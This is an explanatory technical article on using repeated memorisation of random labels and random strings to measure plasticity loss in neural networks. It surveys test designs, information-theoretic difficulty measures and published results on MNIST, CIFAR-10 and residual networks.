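# Memorising Random Labels and Random Strings as a Test of Whether Neural Networks Can Still Learn

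## Why make a network memorise labels that mean nothing?

Random-label memorisation tests whether a neural network can still learn after it has learned something else. A researcher takes a fixed set of images, gives each one a random label, and trains the network until it reproduces the labels. The researcher then assigns new random labels to the same images and trains the same network again, repeating this for perhaps fifty rounds. The labels have no connection with the images, so the network can only memorise them. If it memorises the fortieth set more slowly or less completely than a new network would, it has become harder to train. Researchers call this decline plasticity loss, where plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new from its current state. A variant of the test for language models uses strings of random characters.

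Whether a network can still learn matters in practice because few networks are now trained in a single stage. Developers fine-tune, align and update them, and Cheng notes in *Local Redundancy* (2026) that plasticity loss in an early stage compromises learning in later ones. The usual remedy, according to Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), is to abandon the existing network and start again with a fresh one, trained on all the data collected so far. Doing this for a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

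### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It computes in layers. Each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

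A fresh network is one whose weights are still random, as they are at the start of training. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent computes which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a short step in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

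Four network designs recur in the literature. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same weights at every position. A residual network, or ResNet, adds connections that skip over layers. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence using connections through which each position can use information from other positions.

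Most of the images come from three collections: MNIST (60,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and airplanes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

### The discovery that networks fit noise

Random labels entered deep learning through *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) investigated why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on images they have not seen. Much of the existing theory linked good performance on new data to some limit on what a model could fit. To test whether such a limit applied, they replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an airplane. They changed nothing else, not even the learning-rate schedule.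 The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional designs, here in reduced versions.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
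| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no relation to the images. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without being tuned for the task. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because photographs from the same category resemble each other, which makes it harder to learn different labels for them.

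Networks' ability to fit random labels was awkward for theory. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a model family's flexibility, is essentially the family's average success at matching random labels. For these networks it must be close to its maximum, where it guarantees nothing about new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only the simple functions in the family, random labels should have produced high training error, which they did not. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the behaviour is less puzzling, because simple linear models reproduce it and frameworks several decades old explain it.

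The study of plasticity relies on the experimental fact that a fresh network of ordinary size can memorise random labels with ordinary training, and it depends little on who is right in this debate. When a network fails to memorise them, the failure therefore needs an explanation. But there are exceptions. AlexNet trained with weight decay did not converge on random labels, so an experimenter has to check that the fresh network succeeds under the exact settings in use.

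### How learning noise differs from learning real data

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that fitting noise differs from ordinary learning in several respects. In one experiment they trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified some examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, as one would expect if it learns common patterns first. With noise, the differences between examples were much smaller. Some differences remained when the images were real and only the labels were random, and Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the network still uses some features the images share.

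They also ran tests with only some of the labels corrupted. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. So the network learned the patterns before it memorised the wrong labels. The time to reach 100% training accuracy also grew with the size of the dataset, far more steeply for noise than for real data. This qualifies the "small constant factor" of the earlier paper, because the factor depends on how much there is to memorise.

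They found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made random labels considerably harder to fit but left accuracy on real data much the same. A poor memorisation score can therefore result from how a network is currently being trained, even when its earlier training did no damage and it still performs well on real data.

Networks also memorise during ordinary training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a transformer on ImageNet with the correct labels and attached an extra output layer, trained only to predict a random label for each training image. Training this layer did not change the rest of the network. By the end, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, whereas the same layer on top of untrained weights failed. The network had evidently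 learned information about individual images that the task did not strictly require. Penalising this memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it for a residual network on CIFAR-100, so memorisation may help or hurt depending on the data.

### What makes random labels a controlled test

Many later experiments use the version of the task from Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy's *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023). They drew 1,200 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, gave each a random label, and trained a network for 400 epochs. They then repeated the training with new labels for the same images, for 50 tasks in all. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) still uses the 1,200-image format.

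One can state exactly how much such a task requires a network to store. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A label drawn evenly from ten possibilities carries log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits, and because the draws are independent the amounts simply add up:

1,200 × log₂(10) ≈ 3,986 bits.

Training has to single out one of 10^1200 equally likely labellings. No rule makes this easier, because knowing 1,199 of the labels reveals nothing about the last. By contrast, a network that has learned what a handwritten 7 looks like needs hardly any further information to label the next one.

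The count also shows that accuracy is a slightly deceptive scale. To get a fraction p of the labels right on average, a network must hold at least

1,200 × [log₂(10) − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(9)] bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is correct. At p = 0.1 this is zero, since guessing does as well. At 50% accuracy it is about 884 bits and at 90% about 3,043, which leaves nearly a quarter of the information for the final tenth of the score.

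The experimenter can therefore set the difficulty. Doubling the number of images doubles the number of bits, and using two possible labels instead of ten reduces the total to 1,200 bits. The baseline is also known, since random guessing among k classes gives an accuracy of 1/k, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains in its account of the randomisation test. A network's old answers don't help it after the labels change, because only about 120 of the 1,200 new labels will match the old ones by chance, the same 10% that guessing would achieve.

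Tasks with meaningful labels are harder to match in difficulty than tasks with random labels. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, adding five classes at a time. Accuracy would have fallen even without plasticity loss, because telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling five apart, so they had to train a second network from scratch at every stage to separate the two effects. They also built a long series of tasks from pairs of ImageNet classes, of which there are roughly half a million. Cheng describes the difficulty of these tasks as constant in expectation, but one pair may well be harder to distinguish than the next. With random labels, the images never change, every labelling comes from the same distribution, and the supply of labellings will not run out. Kumar and colleagues assume that all tasks are equally difficult when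 they interpret a falling score as plasticity loss, and random labels largely satisfy that assumption by design. However, a network may become familiar with the images even though the labels are new, which could make later tasks easier.

### What a network could represent and what training can reach

A network might fail to memorise its fortieth labelling because no setting of its weights produces those labels, or because such a setting exists but gradient descent does not reach it from the current weights.

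Networks of the usual size have enough weights to memorise random labels, so lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to do so. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any values to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that each has its own position, and places the switching point of one hidden unit just before each input. It then sets the output weights one at a time along the line. Each unit affects only the inputs after its switching point, so its weight can correct the value at the next input without changing the earlier ones. For 1,200 MNIST images of 784 pixels this takes 3,184 weights, and the networks in the table above have over a million. Earlier labellings do not use up this capacity, because the network does not have to keep them.

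Training can reach only some of the functions a network can represent. Arpit and colleagues distinguish representational capacity, the set of functions that some choice of weights would express, from effective capacity, the set that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. Plasticity is narrower still, covering only what the procedure can reach from one particular set of weights. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A network with a billion weights may be able to represent a rich class of functions, but if all its units are saturated, gradient descent cannot train it to do so. With ReLU units, this happens when every unit's sum is negative for every input. All the units then output zero, and a tiny change in their weights doesn't alter that output, so the gradient is also zero.

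The same can happen in a network that looks healthy. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with n possible inputs. Their task has targets of +1 and −1 for two of the inputs and zero for the rest. At one setting of the weights, the hidden units respond in varied ways to the n − 2 inputs with zero targets but output zero for the other two, and the output weights are also zero. The gradient is then zero in both layers, so the loss stays the same for any learning rate and any number of steps. If the hidden weights are random instead and the hidden layer is wide enough, a single step removes nearly all of the loss with high probability. Wang and colleagues describe the construction as stylised, and it does not show how often real training reaches such a state. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025),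 in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, argue that networks in general lose plasticity by getting trapped like this, in regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave.

The test therefore compares the older network with a fresh one. Both have the same architecture, the same images, equally random labels and the same number of epochs. If the fresh network memorises the labels, then a solution exists and gradient descent can find it in the time allowed, so the older network's failure must come from the state in which it began the task. Lyle and colleagues report an MLP that ended up with trivial performance on relabelled MNIST digits that a fresh network could have learned perfectly.

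"State" here includes the optimiser's state as well as the network's weights. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps running averages of past gradients, and in that experiment the averages were out of date when the labels changed, which disrupted training. Unless the experimenter resets them, a poor score does not by itself show whether the weights or the optimiser caused the problem at the switch. A poor score after a fixed number of epochs also does not show whether the network is stuck or learning slowly, though both count as plasticity loss.

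### Forgetting and generalisation

Plasticity loss, in which a network gets worse at learning new material, is easily confused with catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a second task makes a network worse at the first. The two are entirely distinct in the random-label test. Each image's new label replaces its old one, so the network has to overwrite what it knew. Resetting the weights before each task would cause total forgetting but no plasticity loss. The evidence for plasticity loss is older than deep learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) traces it to psychologists of the early 2000s, who trained small networks on one set of examples, added more, and found higher error on the later examples even after allowing for the number of epochs.

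Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, divide plasticity into trainability, which is the ability to reduce error on the training data, and the ability to do well on unseen data. A network can lose either. They cite Ash and Adams (2020), who found that networks starting from previously trained weights converged faster than newly initialised ones but generalised worse, a loss that training speed alone would not reveal.

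Random labels test only trainability. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports training accuracy for its random-label experiments, because a network cannot generalise from noise, and accuracy on held-out images for the tasks that have a pattern to learn. A network that memorises its fiftieth set of random labels as quickly as its first may still have become worse at generalising from new data to images it was not trained on.

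## How is the repeated memorisation test run and scored?

In the usual test, one network learns a series of tasks, starting each with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. In the version by Kumar and colleagues, each task has 1,200 images and lasts 400 epochs, and the network learns from 16 images at a time. Each epoch therefore takes 75 weight updates, each task takes 75 × 400 = 30,000, and the full run of 50 tasks takes 1.5 million. The network gets no signal when the labels change.

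The initial weights, the choice of images and the labels are all random, so researchers repeat the whole run with different random seeds. Kumar and colleagues report ten runs, and *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) reports thirty.

There are two ways to decide whether the network has lost plasticity. Kumar and colleagues look for a score that falls from task to task. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* uses a "gap to scratch", which is a fresh network's score on a task minus the score of the network that has trained on all the earlier tasks. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a network scores 80% on its first task, 95% on its fifth and 88% on its fiftieth. Its score has fallen since the fifth task, but a fresh network would score about 80% on the fiftieth, as this one did on its first. The gap is about −8 points, so by this measure the network has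 not lost plasticity.

### Testing copies of a network

In a chain, the same tasks cause the damage and measure it. A probe instead measures any damage from a separate main training run, which can be anything, such as learning to play a video game. The experimenter pauses the main training at intervals to test copies of the network. Lyle and colleagues (2023) paused every 5,000 updates, trained copies of the current network on ten random target functions for 2,000 updates each, and recorded the final losses. The main training then resumed from the saved weights, so the probing did not affect it.

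Probing can measure the effect of any kind of training, but it takes a lot of compute. Testing ten targets for 2,000 updates each adds 20,000 updates for every 5,000 of training. A chain needs no extra updates, but it measures only how training on random labels affects a network.

### Two definitions of plasticity

Both designs measure how well a network fits new random targets from its current weights. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, defined this formally as target-fitting capacity:

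C(N, O, D) = E_f [ E_x [ (g_θ′(x) − f(x))² ] ], where θ′ = O(θ₀, P_X, f).

Here N is a network with its current weights θ₀, O is the optimiser, including how long it runs, and D supplies the inputs x (from a distribution P_X) and the random target functions f. E is an average. To compute C, one draws a target function, trains the network on it to get new weights θ′, and measures the squared difference between the network's outputs g_θ′(x) and the targets. C is the average of this squared difference over inputs and many target functions. Despite its name, C is an error, so a higher value means a less adaptable network.

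The 2023 paper turned this round so that a higher value means more plasticity:

P(θ_t) = b − E_ℓ [ ℓ(θ_t*) ], where θ_t* = O(θ_t, ℓ).

θ_t stands for the weights at time t in the main training, ℓ for the loss on a random set of targets, and θ_t* for the weights after training on those targets. The constant b is the loss of some simple baseline. One choice is to predict the average target every time, which gives a squared error equal to the variance of the targets. A network that does no better than the baseline has a plasticity of zero.

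The change in plasticity since the start of training is

P(θ_t) − P(θ₀) = E[ℓ(θ₀*)] − E[ℓ(θ_t*)].

The baseline b cancels out, so if a fresh network ends with an average loss of 0.05 and the older one with 0.40, the change is −0.35.

For random labels, P can be read in bits. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and its usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Guessing evenly among ten labels gives a loss of log₂(10), or 3.32 bits per image. If b is set to this value, plasticity is the average number of bits per image that the network learns within its budget, and multiplying by 1,200 gives the total for the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use the same sum, which they call total memorisation, to measure how much a network has stored.

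### What the optimiser, budget and targets decide

Neither definition specifies the optimiser, the length of training or the targets. The optimiser matters because training from the same weights may be slow with one optimiser and easy with another. Lyle and colleagues therefore tested each network with the same optimiser used in its main training.

The test mostly measures learning speed when the network gets few training updates, and whether it can fit the targets at all when it gets very many. The 2023 probes used 2,000 updates because that was enough for a fresh network to solve the task. Older networks in that study tended to improve more slowly rather than level off at a high loss, so allowing many more updates might have shown less plasticity loss.

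The targets must not depend on the network's own state. Lyle and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that can output only zero. In a game that rarely gives rewards, such a network would fit its targets immediately and seem perfectly adaptable, although it could learn nothing else.

Targets also vary in how much structure they have. In their chain of MNIST tasks, Lyle and colleagues (2022) used the outputs of a small random network as smooth targets, since such a network tends to give similar images similar values. To remove this structure, they multiplied the outputs by 1,000 and took the sine. A difference of 0.01 between the outputs for two similar images then becomes 10, which is more than a full cycle of the sine (about 6.28), so the two targets are unrelated and fitting them amounts to memorisation. Some of the larger networks declined on less structured targets but not on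 easier ones.

The 2023 probes used a similar sine function, but Lyle and colleagues centred the targets on the current network's average output. A game-playing network's average output drifts away from zero as it learns to predict rewards, while a fresh network's stays close to zero. Targets centred on zero would have given the fresh network an advantage unrelated to plasticity.

### Settings in use

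The table shows how much the chains differ in size. The number of bits is the number of images times log₂ of the number of possible labels.

| Study | Images | Targets | Bits per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 1,200 from MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 10 random labels | 3,986 | 50 |
| Lyle and colleagues (2022) | 1,000 from MNIST | Random functions, or whether the digit is below a threshold | No fixed number | 30 or 10 |
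| Kastner and colleagues | 2,048 from MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 10 random labels | 6,803 | 100 |
| Kastner and colleagues | 16,384 from ImageNet | 1,000 random labels | 163,279 | 100 |

The number of training updates per task also varies, from 3,000 or 5,000 in Lyle and colleagues (2022) to 30,000 in Kumar and colleagues. Lyle and colleagues describe their settings as the fastest and least compute-intensive in which they could observe the decline.

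The number of tasks can change the conclusion. In one experiment, *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* modified a network by subtracting the average from its inputs and the outputs of its hidden layers. The modified network was about 99% accurate over tasks 31 to 50 and seemed to have kept its plasticity. In longer runs, its accuracy averaged about 63% over tasks 181 to 200.

### Final accuracy and average online accuracy

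The simplest score is the network's accuracy at the end of each task. Kumar and colleagues and Kastner and colleagues use average online accuracy instead:

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M) / M,

where M is the number of batches in the task and a_j is the accuracy on batch j. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* specifies that a_j is the accuracy just before the network learns from that batch. Kastner and colleagues prefer the average because two networks can reach the same final accuracy although one needs far fewer steps. If both end at 100%, final accuracy cannot separate them.

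However, the average combines speed with final fit, so a slow network can score the same as one that gets stuck. A network averages 55% if it stays at 10% accuracy for half the task and then jumps to 100%, or if it climbs steadily from 10% to 70% during the first half and then stops improving. The network that reached 100% has memorised all 3,986 bits of a 1,200-image labelling, while 70% accuracy requires only about 1,790 bits. Telling the two apart requires the final accuracy as well or, better, the whole accuracy curve.

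The test could also be scored by how long a network takes to reach some threshold. Song and Ye count the epochs until training accuracy reaches 99%, and leave out runs that do not get there within the training budget. Leaving out those runs suits their purpose, which is to measure how long memorisation takes when it succeeds, but in a test of plasticity it would remove the clearest failures.

### How hard the task should be

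Lyle and colleagues (2022) found the decline easiest to measure on tasks where a fresh network can reach a low loss, but not trivially. A damaged network can still complete a task that is too easy, while even a fresh network fails one that is too hard, which leaves no useful baseline. With 1,000 images to fit, their networks of around a million weights did better on later tasks, whereas smaller ones did worse. They expect larger networks to show the decline too, but only on harder tasks.

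Dividing the bits in a task by the bits a network can store gives a rough common scale for difficulty. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training fresh transformers on random sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A set of N sequences, each S tokens long, from a vocabulary of V tokens contains

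N × S × log₂(V) bits.

With 64 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 2,048, each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Morris and colleagues then calculated how many bits were needed to encode the data using the trained model's predictions. The difference between the original number of bits and this number is the amount the model has memorised. As they added sequences, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

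The models stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the parameter values that store the most.

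Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, so the training budget limits how much a network stores. Song and Ye got about 0.785 bits per parameter from small transformers that memorised random labels for four-token inputs. Because the estimates differ by a factor of more than four, bits per parameter is only a rough guide, especially for image networks, which none of these studies measured.

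Even when the labels fit, memorising them takes longer as they fill more of the network. Song and Ye found that the time to reach 99% accuracy on random labels was close to

12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs,

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill. They fitted this curve for values of f from about 0.02 to 0.51. It gives 21 epochs when the labels fill 5% of capacity, 37 at 10%, 194 at 25% and about 3,100 at 50%.

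The curve suggests one explanation for the sweet spot. Suppose earlier training had halved a network's usable capacity. Labels that used to fill 5% of it would now fill 10%, and the network would need 37 epochs to memorise them instead of 21. If training lasts 400 epochs, its final accuracy would hardly change. But labels that used to fill 25% would now fill 50%, and training would end long before the network had memorised them. The same loss of capacity could therefore have almost no effect on accuracy in one task and greatly reduce it in another. This is only an illustration, because the curve describes fresh transformers.

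Storage capacity does not fully explain why some tasks reveal a decline, however. Kumar and colleagues chose small networks because they argued that limited capacity makes plasticity loss worse. But their MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has 89,610 parameters. It could store about 179,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter, or about 70,000 at Song and Ye's lower figure. A task's 3,986 bits would take up less than 6% of either capacity. The bit count is therefore more useful for identifying tasks that are too hard than for finding those that will show a decline.

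In experiments by Kastner and colleagues, networks could not finish memorising random labels for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet within a single task. Periodically resetting the network worked worst on these tasks, because each reset discarded useful progress. A low score on tasks this hard is weak evidence of plasticity loss, since a fresh network would not finish either.

### Other choices that change the result

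At a task switch, the experimenter can keep the optimiser's state or reset it. The choice matters for Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With default settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. A network that has memorised its labels has tiny gradients, which grow suddenly when the labels change, and the first average adjusts much faster than the second. If the old gradients were negligible and the new ones are steady, Adam's steps ten updates after the switch are about 6.5 times as long as they would be from a fresh start. Resetting the state removes this effect, but Lyle and colleagues (2023) found in their probes that resetting alone did not improve plasticity.

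The scaling of the images also matters. Some experimenters use pixel values between 0 and 1, while others standardise them to average zero. If no pixel is negative, an update that lowers a first-layer unit's sum for one image cannot raise it for any other. Repeated updates like this can push a ReLU unit towards outputting zero for every image. With standardised pixels, the same update may lower the sum for some images and raise it for others. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* reports results for the two scalings separately.

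A random-label chain normally uses the same ten outputs throughout, so at the end of each task the output layer is fitted to labels that the next task replaces. Giving the network a new output layer for each task would avoid this, but the test would no longer show whether the old layer could adapt. Sharing layers can also affect where in the network the problem lies. The same paper studied a transformer and a small language model that shared their output layer or embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) across all tasks. The interventions that worked were the ones that acted on these shared parts.

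Tuning can completely hide the decline. Kumar and colleagues choose the learning rate that gives the highest average online accuracy over the whole run. For an unmodified network, that is sometimes a low rate, and the network then loses little plasticity but learns every task rather poorly. If they had tuned on the first task alone, they might have chosen a higher rate, which would give better results at first but a steeper decline later. A flat accuracy curve is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is also high.

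### Comparison tasks that have a pattern

Researchers often use random labels alongside tasks that have a pattern. In a class-shuffled task, whole classes swap labels. For example, all dog images might get the label that airplanes had before, and all airplane images might get the label for ships. A network that can already tell the classes apart only needs to learn which label goes with each class. For ten classes, that is log₂(10!), or about 22 bits of information, compared with 3,986 bits for 1,200 random labels.

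A network can solve class-shuffled tasks by keeping its internal features and permuting its output layer. Kastner and colleagues write that this also works for random-label tasks, but it fails when labels are drawn separately for each image. The 120 or so images that share a label in one task will be spread across all ten labels in the next, and permuting the outputs cannot separate them.

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, used permuted classes to compare residual networks that had gained new units in different places during training. Those that grew only in their final classifying layers adapted fastest. This is unsurprising for permuted classes, since the useful features can stay the same.

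Permuted MNIST changes the images instead of the labels. Each task applies one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. The 7s no longer look like 7s, but they still resemble each other. A fresh MLP has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement is equally hard for it. Kumar and colleagues run 500 tasks of 10,000 images each, and the network sees each image only once per task, over 625 updates. Because every batch contains images that are new to the network in that task, average online accuracy reflects generalisation as well as learning speed. In the random-label test, where the network makes 400 passes through the same data, this measure reflects almost only memorisation.

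In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025) used class-shuffled CIFAR-10 and Permuted MNIST as well as random labels, and also reported accuracy on held-out images. On the tasks with a pattern, their modified network, which kept its weights from task to task, did better than one trained from scratch on each task. Earlier training can therefore help a network on these tasks, and this help may hide some loss of plasticity.

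## Do image networks get worse at each new random labelling?

Most image networks get worse at each new random labelling, at least when trained with Adam. In published experiments, several networks started near 100% accuracy and fell to chance within 50 tasks. The size of the decline depends on the network, its inputs and its training. In the earliest of these experiments, the largest networks instead got better at later tasks.

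### Thirty targets for a thousand digits

Lyle and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU MLPs of many widths and depths on 1,000 MNIST images. In their main experiment, each network had to fit 30 smooth target functions in turn. A different random network with two hidden layers of 30 units computed each target function. They multiplied the targets by ten because otherwise a network could get a low error by predicting the same number for every image. The error at the end of each task rose over the sequence, most of all in the smallest networks.

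Two variants in the appendix gave the same pattern. One used the sine-scrambled targets, which a network can only memorise. In the other, the labels showed whether the digit in each image was below a threshold, which rose by one at every task. In both, the error rose in small networks, and extra width or depth slowed the rise. In the largest networks, which had around a million parameters for 1,000 images, the error fell from task to task, which is positive transfer.

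The threshold variant is weaker evidence than the other two because its tasks are not equally hard. In the first task every image has the target zero, so a network only has to always output zero. Part of the later rise in error may therefore come from harder tasks rather than lost plasticity. But each new threshold changes the target for only one digit, or about 100 of the 1,000 images. If the small networks did lose plasticity here, they did so with far fewer labels changing between tasks than in a random-label chain.

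The positive transfer also may not last over longer sequences, since these had at most 30 tasks. The 200-task runs in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* showed that a network's performance can stay steady for 50 tasks and fall much later.

### Random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues used ten random labels instead of numerical targets. They trained a small MLP on MNIST and, on CIFAR-10, a network with two convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by two layers of 100 units. They compared several remedies for plasticity loss with a baseline network trained with Adam without any remedy. On all five of their task sequences, two of which used random labels, the baseline either lost a great deal of plasticity or performed poorly overall.

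The tuning rule makes this baseline less reliable because it can favour a low learning rate that hides the decline. Tuning gave the untreated network a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR-10 but 0.0001 on MNIST. The MNIST baseline may therefore understate how much an untreated network would decline at the higher rate.

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, from November 2026, tests an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units on the same CIFAR-10 format, at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. The table gives the median over ten runs of average online accuracy on tasks 31 to 50, for seven activation functions (the nonlinear function each unit applies). GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU. ELU levels off at a negative value for very negative sums. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero.

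| Activation function | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Standardised pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| GELU | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| SiLU | 12.3% | 11.3% |
| ELU | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 38.8% | 89.7% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 72.6% | 96.6% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.3 | 84.5% | 97.9% |

The figure of 11.3% recurs because it is about what a network scores if it learns only which label is most common and gives that answer for every image. With 1,200 labels drawn at random from ten, the most common label belongs to about 137 images on average, or 11.4% of them. The ReLU network with pixels from 0 to 1 was reduced to this. By the end of task 50, every unit in its second hidden layer was dead, meaning that it output zero for every image, so the network could no longer tell images apart.

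Standardising the pixels raised late accuracy by 51 points for leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01. It made almost no difference for the first four functions, which ended near chance with or without it.

### Decline or failure from the start?

A low score on tasks 31 to 50 shows a decline only if the network did better on earlier tasks. With pixels from 0 to 1, the ReLU network averaged only 13.3% on its first task, and 98.5% of the units in its first hidden layer were dead by the end of that task. Because a fresh network also fails at these settings, we can't use the late score to tell how earlier labellings affected the network.

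Subtracting the average image from the inputs made the same network clearly decline, from an average of 98.1% on the first task to 11.3% on tasks 31 to 50. In a separate comparison, a network using ELU and standardised pixels fell from an average of 97.1% on its second task to 10.2% on its eleventh, losing nearly all of its ability within ten labellings.

An ELU network on MNIST collapsed with much shorter tasks of 6,000 updates, averaging 16.9% accuracy on its eleventh labelling. The experimenters had reset Adam's running averages just before that labelling, so out-of-date averages cannot explain the collapse. A second network shared the same first task, but the experimenters capped the size of its weights from then on, and it averaged 80.8% on the eleventh labelling.

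A convolutional network gave less consistent results. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* trained one on 30 random labellings of CIFAR-10 images, with the averages subtracted from its inputs and hidden layers. In a first set of runs, which used a lower-precision number format called TF32, accuracy over tasks 21 to 30 ranged from 11.1% to 91.7% across runs, with a median of 17.8%. Without TF32, the mean was 49.5%, and four of the ten runs collapsed. Because rounding can change the result this much, a handful of runs is not enough to measure the decline.

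The result also depends on whether plasticity is measured by accuracy or by loss. When the experimenters also limited the network's biases (the constants added to each unit's sum), its accuracy over tasks 21 to 30 rose to 94.2%. On the next task it reached 98.6% over the last 3,000 updates, yet its average cross-entropy loss over those updates was about 169. Guessing evenly among ten labels gives a loss of 2.3. The few wrong answers were so confident that their average loss must have been about 12,000. The network therefore did far worse than guessing under the loss-based definition from 2023, even though it had kept its plasticity as measured by accuracy.

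### Larger image sets and residual networks

Liu and Mou tested larger networks on more images. Their MNIST network was a four-layer MLP with 256 units per layer and layer normalisation, which rescales the sums in each layer to a standard average and spread for every image. In each task, the network trained on random labels for 5,120 images, or about 17,000 bits, in batches of 512 for 240 epochs. The learning rate was 0.001, the best of the four they tried. When the labels changed abruptly between tasks, training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of random guessing after 50 tasks. In a further experiment with the same kind of network, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks.

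This collapse happened after surprisingly little training. Each task ran for 240 epochs of ten batches, or 2,400 updates, so 50 tasks took 120,000 updates. A network trained in the format of Kumar and colleagues receives that many in its first four tasks.

The result also seems to conflict with their finding that layer normalisation reduced plasticity loss somewhat. Different settings could explain this, since the earlier normalised MNIST network trained at a tenth of the learning rate and on fewer than a quarter as many images. Both results also fit the view that layer normalisation helps a little but cannot prevent a collapse.

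For photographs, Liu and Mou used ResNet-18, a standard residual network with about 11 million parameters. They trained it to memorise random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and, separately, for the 100,000 training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each CIFAR-10 task contained about 166,000 bits, roughly 40 times as many as a 1,200-image task, and took 24,000 updates. Each Tiny-ImageNet task contained about 764,000 bits, roughly 190 times as many as a 1,200-image task, and took 48,000 updates. The untreated network lost trainability on both datasets.

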